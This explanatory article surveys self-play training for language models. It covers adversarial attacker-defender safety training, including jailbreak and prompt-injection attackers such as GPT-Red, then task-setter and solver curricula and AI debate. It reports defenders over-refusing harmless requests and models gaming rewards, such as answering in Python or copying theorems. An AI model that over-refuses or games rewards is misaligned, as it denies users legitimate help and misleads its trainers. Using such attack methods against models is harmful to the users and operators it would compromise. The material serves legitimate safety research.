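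Self-RedTeam's seeds partly address this objection. La Malfa and colleagues leave them out of their analysis, so the attacker is free to send only malicious prompts. In training, a quarter of the defender's prompts are harmless seeds that the attacker doesn't change, and another quarter are harmless seeds that it must rewrite without making them harmful. A defender that always refuses loses the reward for answering these prompts. If that reward is large enough, refusing everything is no longer a best response. The designer has to choose the size of the reward, as with the value of *c* in the refusal game.

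In practice, the seeds prevented blanket refusal but not always excessive refusal. WildJailbreak includes harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, and the untrained Llama model answered 98% of them. After self-play without private reasoning, it answered only 53%. With private reasoning it answered 85%, and adding the imitation training raised this to 94%. The model trained without private reasoning still answered 98% of the questions in XSTest, a set of simpler harmless questions that sound dangerous. It had learned to refuse requests that looked like attacks, including many harmless ones.

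Safety training without self-play can have this problem too. When Self-RedTeam's developers tested a rival method of this kind, the Llama model's compliance on XSTest fell from 92% to 0.4%.

### Self-RedTeam against static opponents

In the July 2026 version of the paper, Self-RedTeam made all five models much harder to jailbreak. The share of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests that produced a harmful reply fell from 86% to 49% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 68% to 21% for the ordinary Llama model. Live attacks that adapted to the model's replies were harder to stop. One attack, which spread its requests over several turns, succeeded on 88% of harmful goals against the same Qwen model before training and 80% afterwards.

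The developers also checked whether the models had merely learned to satisfy WildGuard. They trained the Qwen model with a different judge and graded it with WildGuard, and it did slightly better on most safety measures than the version trained with WildGuard. This is good evidence that the models had not learned a trick that works on only one judge, though both judges could miss the same failures.

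To find out what self-play added, the developers trained the same models on a fixed list of prompts, with the same imitation training. The table compares the two approaches. "Shared jailbreaks" come from DAN, a collection that researchers gathered from real users.

| Model | Successful attacks, disguised requests (fixed list / self-play) | Successful attacks, shared jailbreaks (fixed list / self-play) | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered (fixed list / self-play) |
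|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 66% / 54% | 33% / 33% | 99% / 97% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 57% / 49% | 21% / 22% | 99% / 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 51% / 37% | 10% / 11% | 99% / 97% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 26% / 21% | 23% / 24% | 94% / 94% |

Self-play did better on the disguised requests for every model, but those requests come from the same dataset as the training seeds. On the shared jailbreaks it made almost no difference. The comparison also slightly favours self-play, because the attacker's rewrites gave the defender 50% more training examples. The static opponent was a list of prompts that no attacker had rewritten, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of training on disguised prompts from the benefit of training against an attacker that learns.

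The evidence that a learning defender helps the attacker is clearer. When the developers trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. A fixed defender keeps the same weakness, so the attacker can keep exploiting it without finding another.

### AdvGame: two models with different goals

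At Meta, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, rejected both the shared weights and the zero-sum payoff. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models, on the grounds that a model able to write attacks is unsafe as a defender and that a cautious defender makes a poor attacker. (Self-RedTeam's Llama attacker refused to write about a quarter of its attacks.)

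AdvGame argues against a zero-sum payoff, in which the attacker's reward is the opposite of the defender's. The judge scores the defender on whether it answers harmless requests helpfully and deflects harmful ones by replying with safe information on a related subject. Gibberish does neither, so under a zero-sum payoff the attacker could win on every seed by confusing the defender into writing it. The attacker would never have to learn how to make a harmful request look acceptable, and the defender would get no practice at resisting such requests.

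AdvGame therefore gives the attacker its own goal, which is to make the defender comply when the seed request is harmful and deflect when it is harmless. Either way, the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, and gibberish doesn't help either player.

The gibberish problem is more serious with some judges than with others. MAGIC uses a zero-sum payoff and a separate format reward, but its judge labels only harm and refusal. A nonsense reply to a harmless request is neither harmful nor a refusal, so the defender gets the maximum payoff and the attacker gains nothing. However, this rule doesn't reward a good answer more than a bad one.

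#### Choosing between two replies

Paulus and colleagues also replaced numerical scores with comparisons, because language models are better at choosing between two replies than at scoring each on a consistent scale. For every seed, the attacker writes two prompts. A faithfulness check identifies any that change the subject. The defender writes two replies to each faithful prompt, and the judge picks the better one. The judge then compares the better replies to the two prompts, and the prompt whose reply came closer to what the attacker wanted wins. A prompt that changes the subject always loses to one that doesn't.

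The judge sees the original seed and the replies, but not the attacker's prompt, so the attacker can't use the prompt to manipulate the judge. The faithfulness check matters because the judge can't see the prompt. Without the check, the attacker could replace one harmless topic with another. The defender would answer the new prompt properly, but the judge would compare the answer with the original seed and mistake it for a deflection.

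Training then makes the winning reply *y_w* more likely and the losing reply *y_l* less likely, relative to the reference model:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the policy favours the winner over the loser much more strongly than the reference model does. The attacker's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of replies. When Paulus and colleagues tried scoring replies one at a time, the defender became both less safe and less useful, even though the reward curves looked better.

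The proof that AdvGame has a single equilibrium relies on the KL penalties. It also lets the defender's reply depend on the original seed and on whether the seed is harmful. In training, however, the defender sees only the attacker's prompt and has to guess the seed behind it. Its best reply to an ambiguous prompt therefore depends on how often this attacker uses such a prompt to disguise a harmful request, which the proof doesn't account for.

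#### Safety and usefulness

The table shows how often WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests succeeded, how often the model answered WildJailbreak's harmless requests that look suspicious, and how the model scored on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult questions. Paulus and colleagues made all the measurements.

| Model | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
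| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 69.6% | 100.0% | 55.5 |
| with Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 98.4% | 52.2 |
| with AdvGame | 8.5% | 94.4% | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 58.6% | 98.8% | 33.6 |
| with Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 72.8% | 13.6 |
| with AdvGame | 6.4% | 69.9% | 41.0 |

AdvGame was much safer than Self-RedTeam on Qwen, and it improved the Arena-Hard score on both models. On Llama, though, the trained defender refused 30% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. A variant with a slightly different loss refused 21% and was just as safe on this benchmark.

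The Qwen defender also held up well against a live, automated attack that keeps revising its prompts. The attack succeeded 45% of the time against the untrained model, 37% against Self-RedTeam and 7% against AdvGame. AdvGame did no better than Self-RedTeam against a method that produces unreadable strings of characters, which succeeded 25% of the time against AdvGame and 23% against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues deliberately left such attacks out of training, where a KL penalty keeps their attacker's text readable. They suggest using a separate filter to catch unreadable attacks.

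It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the new payoff, because AdvGame also differs from Self-RedTeam in its use of separate models, its judge and its training algorithm. It also had a far larger computing budget of up to 768 processor-hours (48 hours on 16 graphics processors), compared with at most 16 processor-hours for a typical Self-RedTeam run on the same type of processor.

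### Does the attacker have to keep learning?

Paulus and colleagues tested whether the defender becomes safer when the attacker learns to jailbreak it. For comparison, they trained the attacker only to write in the correct format, with no reward for successful jailbreaks. The resulting defender was as useful as before but easier to attack, so an attacker that learns to jailbreak does seem to make the defender safer.

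MAGIC gave a different answer. Wen and colleagues also used separate models, but first taught the attacker to rewrite requests by having it imitate thousands of examples, since an untrained model often refused to do so. They then froze each model in turn while training the other. The model in training produces a group of outputs for the same input, and the advantage of each is its distance from the group's average reward, measured in standard deviations:

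$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The full method cut the success rate of disguised harmful requests against Qwen2.5-7B from 70.1% to 19.8%. When Wen and colleagues froze the attacker after its imitation stage, the rate was even lower, at 12.7%, but the defender answered only 81% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 95% for the full method, and was worse at general conversation. Removing the attacker and training on plain harmful requests also gave a rate of 12.7%, but the model then answered only half of the suspicious-looking harmless requests.

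In MAGIC, the learning attacker made the defender more useful but somewhat less safe. The results of MAGIC and AdvGame may differ because MAGIC's frozen attacker had already been trained to write jailbreaks, so the defender could learn from it, while AdvGame's fixed attacker had no such training. Both experiments compared only a few training runs of small models, so neither is conclusive.

MAGIC's headline safety figures also need some caution, because the same judge model supplied the training reward and graded most of the tests. With GPT-4o as the judge, five kinds of automated attack succeeded 44% to 75% of the time against the untrained model, 23% to 67% after Self-RedTeam, and 11% to 55% after MAGIC. The ranking is the same as in the headline figures, but the defender looks less secure. On the larger 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, MAGIC reduced successful attacks further but lowered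 the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 38% to 31%.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft found that the attacker's strength matters. They first trained the attacker alone against GPT-4.1, then updated it and the defender in alternation. Without this head start, the defender quickly dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The defender then got little signal from training, as does any learner far ahead of its opponent.

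A larger attacker produced a safer defender. Disguised harmful requests succeeded 32% of the time against the defender trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and 21% of the time against the one trained with a 14-billion-parameter attacker. But the share of suspicious-looking harmless requests that the defender answered also fell, from 96% to 89%. This may be partly because of how Bullwinkel and colleagues train the defender. They reward it for helpful answers to harmless requests, but their attacker rewrites only harmful ones, so the defender can learn to treat any disguised request as harmful. That shortcut fails in Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC, where the attacker disguises harmless requests too.

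As the attacker grew stronger, it increasingly repeated a few approaches, and two techniques for varying its wording failed to broaden its strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this lack of variety is why their defender remained weak against the shared jailbreaks in DAN, which succeeded about a quarter of the time.

#### Comparing results between papers

Small differences between these methods mean little, because the research groups measured them differently. AdvGame and MAGIC report that WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests succeeded 70% of the time against the untrained Qwen2.5-7B model. For the same model, Self-RedTeam and Microsoft report 86%, and La Malfa and colleagues report 90%. After Self-RedTeam training, the reported rates ranged from 41% to 73%.

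In one of their main comparisons, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft report that their defender answered 96% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 81% for AdvGame. They took the AdvGame figure from Paulus and colleagues, who had measured 82% for the untrained model, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues measured 96% for the same model. Each method therefore left the score almost unchanged, and the apparent advantage comes from the difference between the two groups' measurements.

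### GPT-Red: one attacker and many defenders

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the largest known use of this approach. GPT-Red is an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, planting instructions in material that a chatbot reads while working for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a file. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, the training that follows a model's initial stage of learning from text. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders use the model.

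GPT-Red, the attacker, trained together with a varied population of defenders. Each scenario specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns reward for causing a valid failure. The defenders earn reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so refusing everything is a losing strategy. Training against many defenders should also discourage GPT-Red from relying on one model's weakness.

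OpenAI compared GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 with those of human testers, in scenarios that differed from GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. These are percentages of scenarios, not of single attempts. GPT-5.1 was also a fairly easy target, because OpenAI didn't start using GPT-Red's predecessors to train its public models until GPT-5.3. But by the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. After practising on a simulation, it also achieved all three of its goals against a working AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office.

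The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, was much more resistant. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On several tests of indirect injections, in web browsing and developer tools, it resisted more than 97%. OpenAI also tested the model's general ability and whether it refused legitimate requests, and found that neither had got worse.

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using its attacks to train GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 learned against a fixed attacker that had become strong through earlier self-play. OpenAI then used the same attacker in the test that produced the 0.05%. That result is impressive, and GPT-5.6 hadn't simply memorised the test settings, which were new, but it had already learned from this attacker's style. An early version of GPT-Red also discovered a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI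 says only that the rate is below 10%. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself would be a harder test than either of these.

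## How do a task-setter and a solver train each other?

Chatbots usually practise mathematics and programming on problems that people have collected, along with their answers. In this form of self-play, a task-setter writes the problems instead and changes them as the solver improves. A round usually has five steps:

1. The task-setter writes a problem, often after seeing a few earlier ones.
2. A program discards malformed problems.
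3. The solver attempts the problem several times.
4. A verifier marks each attempt. Where there is no verifier, the most common answer usually counts as correct.
5. The solver earns reward for correct attempts. The task-setter's reward depends on the solve rate, the share of attempts that were correct. Training then updates both roles, either together or in turn.

The designer has to decide how to mark answers to problems nobody has seen before, and which problems should earn the task-setter a reward.

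### From robot arms to chatbots

*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) trained two policies, Alice and Bob, to control a simulated robot arm. Alice moved objects on a table, and the final layout became Bob's goal. Bob then started from the original layout and tried to reproduce the final one. Alice earned five points if Bob failed and none if he succeeded, with small adjustments for valid and invalid goals.

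This reward could not lead Alice to set impossible goals, because Alice had already reached every goal with the same kind of arm. When Bob failed to reach a goal, it could also imitate Alice's movements. After training only on Alice's goals, Bob could do many tasks it had never practised, including stacking blocks and setting a table.

A chatbot, by contrast, can easily write a problem that has no solution. If it also supplies an answer, that answer may be wrong. The task-setter and solver usually start as the same model, so Chen and colleagues see no reason to trust one's answer over the other's.

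*Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) introduced eva, a method that doesn't need a set of correct answers. It starts from human-written prompts. The solver writes several replies to each prompt, and a reward model, a network trained to predict which replies people prefer, scores them. If the best and worst scores are far apart, the solver can do well on the prompt but doesn't do so reliably, so it has something to learn. The task-setter picks mostly prompts with large gaps and rewrites them into harder or different versions. The solver then learns to prefer its best reply to its worst.

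A Gemma model with 9 billion parameters reached a win rate of 60.1% on Arena-Hard when trained with eva, compared with 51.6% after the same training on the original prompts. Only the solver learned, because the task-setter followed a fixed procedure for choosing and rewriting prompts.

### Absolute Zero: problems made from programs

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model in both roles and uses Python as the verifier. Every problem consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest. Suppose the program squares a number, the input is −3 and the output is 9. There are three kinds of task:

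- **Predict the output.** The solver sees the program and −3, and should answer 9.
- **Find an input.** The solver sees the program and 9. Both 3 and −3 are correct, so Python runs the program on the solver's answer instead of comparing it with the original input.
- **Write the program.** The solver sees a short description and half of a set of inputs and outputs. Its program must also work on the hidden half, which discourages it from simply listing the examples.

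Python computes the answers, so the task-setter doesn't need to know them. Python also rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. Valid problems go into a store. The task-setter later receives examples from it, with an instruction to write something different. The store began with a single program that returned its input unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised in code, raising its average score from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics. The average of the two rose from 40.2 to 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Surprisingly, mathematics improved more than programming, even though all the training tasks were about code. But the model was unusually weak at mathematics before this training. Qwen's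 general 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary instruction training averaged 46.7 overall, so some of the gain may be ability that other training would also have brought out.

Gains rose with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points, and its reasoning occasionally included worrying remarks.

### How hard should the problems be?

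If *s* is the solve rate, Absolute Zero's reward for a valid problem is

$$r_{\text{task-setter}}=\begin{cases}1-s & \text{if } 0<s<1\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\end{cases}$$

The table compares this with 1 − |2*s* − 1|, a reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half, and with a flat reward for any mixture of successes and failures.

| Successes in eight attempts | 1 minus the solve rate | Peak at one half | Flat reward |
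|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's reward favours barely solvable problems, but chance limits how hard they can usefully be. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average reward over eight attempts is

$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8$$

The second term accounts for cases where all eight attempts fail and the task-setter gets no reward. The average reward is highest at *p* ≈ 0.26, or about two successes in eight. At *p* = 1/8 the average is only 0.53, because the solver fails every attempt about a third of the time. With 64 attempts per problem, the best *p* falls to about 0.06. The number of attempts therefore affects how hard the problems become, even if the reward formula stays the same.

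Rewarding the task-setter most for problems the solver gets right half the time makes the solver more likely to learn something from each problem. Many of these methods use group-based training, in which the solver learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts get the same mark. With eight attempts, this happens less than 1% of the time when each attempt has a 1/2 chance of success, but 34% of the time when the chance is 1/8.

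The peak also suits methods that rely on voting. A verifier can recognise a single correct answer among eight attempts, but a vote is unlikely to identify the correct answer when only one or two attempts agree. The hardest problems therefore have the least reliable labels.

### R-Zero: answers by majority vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used voting to train a task-setter and a solver on mathematics. The two are separate copies of one model, and each is frozen while the other learns. The task-setter's reward for a question is highest when half the solver's attempts give the most common answer. A penalty lowers the reward for questions worded like others in the same batch.

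The trained task-setter then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label. The method keeps a question only if three to seven of the ten answers match the label, then rewards the solver for giving the labeled answer. This filter removes questions that are too easy and many that are ambiguous. Without it, one model's average score on general reasoning fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

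R-Zero raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1. Training on a human-labelled dataset instead gave 49.0, and using R-Zero first and then the human data gave up to 51.3. With an untrained task-setter, the score rose to only 45.0, so learning to write better questions seems to have accounted for much of the gain. For an 8-billion-parameter model, though, training the task-setter added only 1.6 points.

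Chen and colleagues also used voting and gave the task-setter the flat reward. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward only for using the required answer format, and it reached 83% on multiplication and 55% on equations. Most of the gain on equations may therefore have come from formatting answers correctly.

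### Language Self-Play: instructions without right answers

Voting doesn't work for open-ended requests, because two good replies rarely match. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* scores replies with a reward model instead. In the first version, the task-setter's reward is the negative of the solver's average score on its instruction, so the game is zero-sum. The KL penalty discourages the task-setter from lowering that score by writing meaningless instructions.

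This reward does not require an instruction to be possible to carry out. After 500 training steps, one sample instruction was to explain how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000 steps, one was to create a working submarine that used a single scuba tank, and after 1,500, another was to create a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

In some runs with a different reward model, the solver answered most requests in Python because such answers scored well. To prevent this, the researchers added a quality score to both players' rewards. The frozen reference model gives one point for each of seven criteria, such as a clear instruction and a useful reply. Both players now gain from a sensible exchange, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

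They tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on AlpacaEval by comparing its answers with those of the untrained model. If wins, losses and ties were equally common, the untrained model would win about a third of comparisons against itself. The zero-sum version won 40.1%, the version with the quality score won 40.6%, and ordinary reinforcement learning on a dataset of instructions won 40.9%. Self-play therefore nearly matched training on that dataset. The half-point difference between the two self-play versions is too small to show that the quality score improved the answers, but the score more clearly helped by stopping the game from degenerating.

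### Planting and repairing bugs

Real software gives a task-setter far more material than short programs do. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to plant bugs in existing projects and to repair them. As with Alice's goals, every planted bug has at least one solution, because the original code worked.

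The task-setter explores a project, works out how to run its tests and changes the code so that some tests fail. It then weakens the tests to hide the bug. The solver receives the faulty project and the reverse of those test changes, which shows what the repaired code must do. Before accepting a bug, a program restores each changed file in turn. It rejects the bug if restoring one of the files doesn't make any failing test pass, because that file wasn't part of the bug. The method also removes the project's edit history, where the solver could have found the original code. When the solver fails, its faulty repair can become the starting point for another bug.

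The task-setter receives a reward of 1 − 1.8*s* if some attempts succeed and others fail, −0.8 if all succeed or all fail, and −1 if the bug is invalid. This is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so it ranks valid bugs in the same order. In practice, the difference is that a bug no attempt fixes scores only slightly higher than an invalid one.

The self-play model's scores rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it did better than a model trained on human-written bug descriptions and tests from the same projects. Both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, although self-play training used no such descriptions.

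The instructions to the task-setter still mattered. When Wei and colleagues asked only for bugs, the model made superficial one-line edits that taught the solver little. Telling it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes worked better. Continued self-play also worked better than training only on a fixed set of bugs from earlier rounds, which suggests that continuing to adapt the problems helps. *SWE-growth* (2026) adds a frozen teacher that attempts the same bugs as the solver with an equal budget of steps. If the teacher fixes a bug that the solver could not, the bug is known to be solvable, at least by another model.

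### Rewarding what teaches the solver

A solver can learn very different things from two problems with the same solve rate. A long multiplication may be hard only because it offers many chances to slip, while an equally hard puzzle may require a method that the solver could use elsewhere.

*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates what a problem would teach. A gradient is the direction in which training on an example would change the model's weights. CompassPlay computes one gradient, *g*, for the new problem and its verified solution, and another, *g*_ref, for reference problems that represent the skill the designers want. If the problem has a mixed solve rate, the task-setter earns the cosine of the angle between them:

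$$r=\frac{\langle g,\;g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

The reward is 1 if both would change the weights in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients prevents a problem from scoring well just because it would cause a large change.

In one experiment, *CompassPlay* changed only the task-setter's reward in Absolute Zero's setup. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the task-setter never saw. For the last row of the table, the shared model was trained only on the solver's reward.

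| Task-setter's reward | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient match | 58.4 | 50.4 |
| 1 minus the solve rate | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| None | 55.0 | 48.0 |

The gain in mathematics is uncertain because results varied by almost three points across the three runs with the new reward. The method also can no longer be described as using no outside data. The last row raises a doubt about Absolute Zero, though it comes from a single run. Rewarding difficulty improved programming by about two points and didn't improve mathematics. Most of the benefit seems to have come from solving self-written problems, whether or not the task-setter was rewarded for them.

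The second experiment was in theorem proving and used the proof checker Lean as the verifier. The task-setter saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference gradient came from that proof. The easiest way to match the gradient was to copy the theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, often with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. The corrected method proved as many target theorems as the difficulty reward did in 150 iterations and used 40% fewer processor-hours, though each method was run only once.

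#### Cheaper estimates of difficulty

Measuring a solve rate can take longer than writing the problem, since a single attempt at a software task may take tens of minutes. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced the solver with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. They first had a solver attempt a few thousand generated problems, then trained the probe to predict which ones the solver would solve in one to three of eight attempts. While the task-setter trained, the probe classified each new problem almost instantly.

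The share of programming problems in the target range rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. For software bugs, with a target of one or two successes in three attempts, the share rose from 9.8% to 19.6%. These figures come from real attempts by the solver, so the task-setter hadn't merely learned to exploit the probe's errors. But the probe predicts difficulty, and the figures don't measure how much a solver would learn from the problems. The task-setter also drifted towards a single topic, which Wolf and colleagues reduced by training several probes and using the lowest of their scores.

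#### Partial credit for long tasks

In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the task-setter explores a simulated household or a set of phone-style apps, chooses a task and, like Alice, proves that it is possible by carrying it out. It also saves the state of the environment at each useful step. The solver gets a reward of 1 if it finishes the task. If it fails, its reward is the fraction of saved states it reached, so two failed attempts can have different rewards and the solver can learn from the better one.

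The task-setter's reward is still highest when the solver succeeds in half its attempts at a task, with small bonuses for more steps and more varied actions. A filter rejects tasks with redundant steps, since the bonus for steps would otherwise encourage padding. On AppWorld, which tests how well a model uses apps, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 59.7% of the tasks, compared with 51.9% for the best rival self-play method and 62.7% for training on human-written tasks. With smaller models, Explorer-Zero beat the same rival by 18.7 points on household tasks and 7.2 on simulated science experiments.

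Other measures of a useful problem depend on the subject. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had a model write planning problems, such as allocating limited resources, and used exact optimisation software to find the answers. It rewarded problems in which many constraints shared the same variables, because these can't be solved piece by piece. This worked better than a reward based on the solve rate.

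### A verifier that accepts no wrong programs

Unit tests check a program on particular inputs, so a faulty program can pass all of them. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used formal verification instead. The task-setter writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what a program must do. The solver writes the program in Rust, along with a proof that it meets the specification for every permitted input. A tool called Verus checks the proof. Verus is sound, meaning it accepts only programs that meet their specifications. But it sometimes rejects correct programs, so Wilf and colleagues trained the solver only on accepted programs and didn't penalise rejected ones.

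The task-setter's weights never change. It adapts through its prompt, which contains earlier specifications, each labelled from "easy" to "impossible" based on the solver's current solve rate, and a request for a new one at a chosen level. The experiment started with 274 specifications translated from another programming language. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of ten attempts, for two separate sets of problems.

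| Method | MBPP, one / ten attempts | HumanEval, one / ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus, an earlier method without training | 6.5 / 24.6 | 7.2 / 18.0 |
| Training without new problems | 11.0 / 31.2 | 11.0 / 20.0 |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | 25.3 / 41.5 | 16.2 / 23.1 |

Training on newly generated problems more than doubled the model's success rate on MBPP when it had one attempt per problem. The relative gains were smaller with ten attempts, especially on HumanEval, so part of the improvement came from reliably solving problems the model could already solve occasionally. Generating more problems and running more rounds improved the results further.

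Soundness doesn't guarantee that a specification is worth meeting. For example, if a specification requires only that the output be a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list is correct. The choice of specifications therefore matters, and Wilf and colleagues found that varied ones of suitable difficulty were important to the result.

### Why gains level off

R-Zero's gains didn't last. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after 15 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked after 45 steps and then fell sharply. Huang and colleagues checked R-Zero's labels for samples of 200 questions against GPT-4o's answers, which they assumed to be correct.

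| Training step | Mathematics score | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.1 | 79% |
| 30 | 48.4 | 69% |
| 45 | 49.1 | 63% |
| 60 | 46.5 | not reported |

The questions had become harder. The solver from step 15 answered 59% of the first set correctly but only 47% of the third. By then, more than a third of the labels were wrong, and training rewarded the solver for repeating those errors. The filter can't catch a wrong answer that five of the ten attempts share. The fall in label accuracy is a plausible cause of the decline, but the experiment doesn't isolate it from other changes during training.

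Wrong labels can't be the only reason gains level off, because this can also happen when a program checks the answers. After about 200 training steps, Absolute Zero's 3-billion-parameter model stopped improving on tasks like those in its training, while the larger models kept improving.

The task-setter can also run out of new kinds of problem. R-Zero penalises similar wording within a batch, but *R-Diverse* found that differently worded questions often tested the same skill. One of its remedies is to store earlier questions and penalise new ones that resemble them. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the task-setter stagnates early in training, at about the time R-Zero's solver stops improving, and that standard measures of diversity don't detect the stagnation.

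*Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, attributes the plateau to both roles starting from the same model. They therefore tend to settle near the limit of that model's existing knowledge. Specifying the subject, the number of tools and the form of the conversation helped keep the problems varied.

Wei and colleagues argue more broadly that self-play without outside material limits what the players can learn. For example, someone who could interact only with Python might learn every detail of the language but would never discover most of what real software projects contain. Their method draws on those projects, which is one way to give the players something new to learn.

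Yu and colleagues expect both problems to be worse for open-ended tasks. Without a reliable measure of success, the task-setter can't match tasks to the solver's ability, and may swing between trivial requests and ones that are far too hard. It also tends to write clean, familiar tasks and neglect rarer ones, such as interpreting a subtle metaphor.

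## How do a proposer, a critic and a judge train each other?

A program can check a proof or test repaired software, but it can't tell whether a literature review is accurate or a research plan is sound. A person or another model has to judge such work, and a judge who couldn't have produced the answer may also miss what is wrong with it. In this form of self-play, the judge hears the critic's case against the proposer's answer and then decides whether to accept the answer, which determines both players' rewards. Researchers hope the judge can settle one narrow dispute even when it couldn't assess the whole answer alone.

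### Debate as a training method

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training chatbots by having them debate before a judge. In the basic version, two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person then decides which copy gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum. The copies choose their own answers, so both may give the same one. After training, users can take the opening answer without running a debate.

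Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither player can change the judge's mind again. The judge has heard only one line of argument, but each player had a reason to choose its strongest reply at every turn, so the outcome is evidence that the arguments they left out would not have changed the decision.

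A mathematical example shows how much a weak judge could learn. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Alice, the proposer, states the total and the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob, the critic, points to it. Alice then divides that half, and after about 20 divisions the players disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. If Alice told the truth from the start, Bob has no false count to point to.

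Irving and colleagues generalised this with a theorem. Let *H* be a quick calculation that the judge performs on the finished transcript. For any question *q* in a class called PSPACE, there is an *H* such that

$$q \text{ is true}\iff \exists x_0\;\forall x_1\;\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge finds in her favour. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time. If Alice has no opponent, the judge can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues call this comparison an analogy because it assumes perfect players and a judge that works like a program.

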